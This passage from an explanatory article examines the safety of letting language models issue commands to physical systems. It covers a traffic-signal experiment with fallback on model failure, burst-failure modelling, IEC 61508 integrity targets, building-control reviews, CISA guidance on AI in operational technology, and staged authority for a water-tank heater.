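The language model, Llama-2-7B, only reads messages such as "Ambulance approaching from North and going toward South" and writes 16 zeros and ones that mark which movements through the junction need priority. If the model times out or the connection fails, the code sets all 16 to zero, and the controller continues without emergency priority.

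| Probability of model failure | Average wait, emergency vehicles | Average wait, all vehicles | Vehicles passing per interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 s | 77.5 s | 9.26 |
| 0.1 | 28.4 s | 76.8 s | 9.98 |
| 0.5 | 47.9 s | 76.2 s | 10.15 |
| 1 | 72.4 s | 74.9 s | 10.31 |

When the model always failed, emergency vehicles waited three times as long as when it worked, but traffic as a whole waited slightly less, presumably because other vehicles didn't have to give way. Emergency vehicles still waited less than under fixed signal timings, where the average wait was 91 seconds. The fallback is therefore a good one, and ordinary traffic never depends on the language model.

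The two middle rows add little to this. Payra and colleagues give the expected result at failure probability $p$ as a weighted average of the two extremes:

$$(1-p) \times 23.5 + p \times 72.4$$

This gives 28.4 seconds at 0.1 and just under 48 at 0.5, almost exactly the values in the table. Only about one episode in 20 contains an emergency, so measured averages would probably have strayed further from the formula, and these two values may have been calculated. The numbers of passing vehicles don't fit the formula, which gives 9.37 at 0.1, while the table has 9.98.

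The experiment also covers only failures that the code detects. A list of 16 digits that gave priority to the wrong road would be valid, and the controller would act on it. Payra and colleagues compared seven models on 200 emergency messages and chose the most accurate, but they didn't include valid but wrong lists in the failure test.

### Why bursts need their own test

SIGMA's simulation makes one random draw per episode to determine whether the model fails, and each episode contains at most one emergency event, so a failure loses at most one message. A real outage could affect several ambulances in a row, with the queue from one delaying the next. It could also begin after the lights had started to clear a road. The simulation never produces these situations, so its results may understate the harm from a burst of failures.

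Drawing failures independently for each decision would also understate the risk. If 1% of outputs fail independently, three failures in a row, which were enough to overheat the tank in an earlier example, occur only about once every 116 days.

A simple model of bursts has two states, normal and outage. At each step an outage begins with probability $a$ or, if one is under way, ends with probability $b$. Then

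$$\text{share of failed outputs} = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad \text{average length of an outage} = \frac{1}{b}$$

With $b = 0.1$ and $a = 0.00101$, the share of invalid outputs is still 1%, or 86 a day, but they now come in outages that average ten steps. Dangerous outages, those of at least three steps, occur about seven times a day, which is about 800 times as often as before. A builder who has logs from a live loop can estimate $a$ and $b$ from them, and one without logs can try several outage lengths.

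### Test results and functional-safety targets

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety functions in electrical and electronic systems, sets targets for dangerous failures at each of four safety integrity levels (SILs). A safety function keeps equipment in a safe state, for example by cutting the heater's power at 90 °C. The table gives the targets for functions that work continuously or must act more than once a year, and the testing time needed to show with 95% confidence that the dangerous failure rate is below the upper limit.

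| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Testing time without a dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

The testing times come from the earlier rule that $n$ trials without a failure give an upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate, with each hour counted as a trial. After a test of 1,000 valid replies, the rate on the tank could still be about one invalid output an hour, which is 100,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1. The three-year test described earlier shows fewer than one invalid output a year, but its upper bound is still 11 times that limit.

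However, these are rates of different things. A malformed output becomes a dangerous failure only if every later layer lets it through and the tank is in a state where it does harm. Suppose 1% of the model's outputs are invalid, which is 3.6 an hour. The parser and validator miss one in 10,000 of them, and one in 100 of those would overheat the tank. A separate thermal switch, which cuts the power at 90 °C, fails one time in 100. The rate of dangerous failures from invalid outputs is then

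$$3.6 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} = 3.6 \times 10^{-8} \text{ per hour}$$

The combined failure rate is within the SIL 3 range, although the model fails several times an hour. The multiplication is correct only if the layers fail independently. If the safety filter and the thermal switch share a sensor that reads 5 °C low, neither will act in time.

The calculation also leaves out commands that are valid but wrong. Constrained decoding can make these more common while removing the invalid ones, so a builder who relied on the invalid-output rate would conclude that the loop was safer and might weaken the later checks.

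The rate can also change suddenly. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents while the hardware running the model was faulty. Malformed tool calls appeared in 2.3% to 61.4% of the faulty runs, depending on the model, and the agents recovered in 3.3% to 25.9% of the runs that had them. The model with the fewest malformed calls also recovered least often, so a low rate of malformed calls doesn't show that a system handles them well when they occur. In 1.3% to 11.3% of runs, the model repeated a single token until it reached its length limit.

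A low failure count alone wouldn't make a language model compliant with IEC 61508. The standard also sets requirements for how developers specify, design and test safety software, because software faults come from design errors, not wear. If a control system isn't built to the standard, its owner can't claim that its dangerous failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour, however well it has performed. The tank's builder would therefore put the safety function in the thermal switch and treat the language model as equipment that may fail at any time.

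### Should the model advise or control?

The review of building systems recommends "LLM advisory only; physics layer decides" for closed-loop control, meaning that a controller based on the building's physics makes the final decision. Of the 66 studies it covers, three were close to ready for industry to adopt and 63 were still research. Of the 15 studies on control, 12 tested their systems only in simulation. The review's other reasons are that models reply slowly and sometimes reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

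*When control meets large language models*, a survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), similarly describes language models as tools that extend what control engineers can do without replacing them.

The case for direct control rests on performance. In a simulated Chicago winter, ThermoLLM kept offices far more comfortable than fixed rules did. In the real office covered by the review, energy use fell by 47.9% when the language model chose the settings. The review also describes a simulation matched to a hospital's cooling plant, in which a language model saved 1.9% more energy than an expert's rules. According to the review, the main alternatives, model predictive control and controllers trained by trial and error, also have few demonstrations in real buildings.

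These results make direct control worth studying, but they don't show how much authority a model should have. The office trial didn't cover a full heating or cooling season, and average energy use doesn't measure how bad the worst command was. The review is also limited because one person classified all the studies and it left out preprints, where much of the newest work appears.

The advisory and direct approaches are more similar than their names suggest. ThermoLLM chooses setpoints without human approval, but its code rejects any outside fixed ranges, and conventional equipment does the heating and cooling. In the tutorial by Vyas and colleagues, the language model also proposes actions but never has the authority to carry them out. The remaining dispute is over how much information about the physical system the deciding layer needs. For example, a check based on a physical model would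 reject full power at 88 °C, which a range check would accept.

The tutorial also lists cases in which a language model isn't worth using: when existing rules already cover the problem, when the plant needs a response within milliseconds, or when engineers can list the possible faults in advance. Existing rules already cover the tank heater as described here.

### Official guidance

Government agencies from seven countries, led by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, addressed the question in December 2025. Their guidance, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), covers the computers that run industrial equipment and critical infrastructure. It focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents because they raise more complicated safety and security problems than older statistical methods.

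SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* reports that the guidance stresses training staff so that they don't rely too heavily on AI and can troubleshoot it. It also quotes Marcus Fowler, an executive at the security company Darktrace Federal, who reads the guidance as urging caution about safety decisions that depend primarily on a language model because, he says, these models are unpredictable and hard to explain. This is a vendor's summary, but it agrees with the review's position.

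The warning about overreliance also applies to advisory systems. An operator who approves every suggestion within two seconds isn't checking them, so in practice the model has direct control. A test of an advisory system should include some bad suggestions and measure how many of them operators approve.

### Model-written commands on Mars

The Perseverance drives are a documented case in which people and software checked a model's commands before a real machine carried them out. The model used orbital photographs and ground-slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints, according to JPL.

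JPL ran the commands through its virtual rover to make sure they were fully compatible with the real rover's flight software. This check tested whether the commands were valid for that machine. Judging whether the route was wise also requires accurate terrain data, because a virtual rover can't detect a rock that is missing from its map.

Two successful drives show that this arrangement can work, but they provide almost no information about how often it would fail. With no failures in two trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 78%. The checks and the engineers' authority to reject the plan made the drives safe.

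### Giving the tank's model authority in stages

Nobody can approve a heater command every ten seconds, so on the tank, code has to decide whether to accept each one. The builder can start by running the model in the background, logging its commands while the conventional controller heats the water. This allows invalid outputs to be counted on real sensor data without risk. But the test covers only the states that the conventional controller creates, so it can't show how the model would handle the results of its own mistakes.

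If those counts and the acceptance test are good, the model could next choose the target temperature, between 65 and 85 °C, while the conventional controller runs the heater. Letting the model control the heater directly would require evidence that this works better, which seems unlikely for such a simple tank. At every stage, the thermal switch works without the model, and operators can take over. The review recommends the same protections in any building, along with a log of every prompt and output and a test on data from that building. Each new version of the model should start in the background again.
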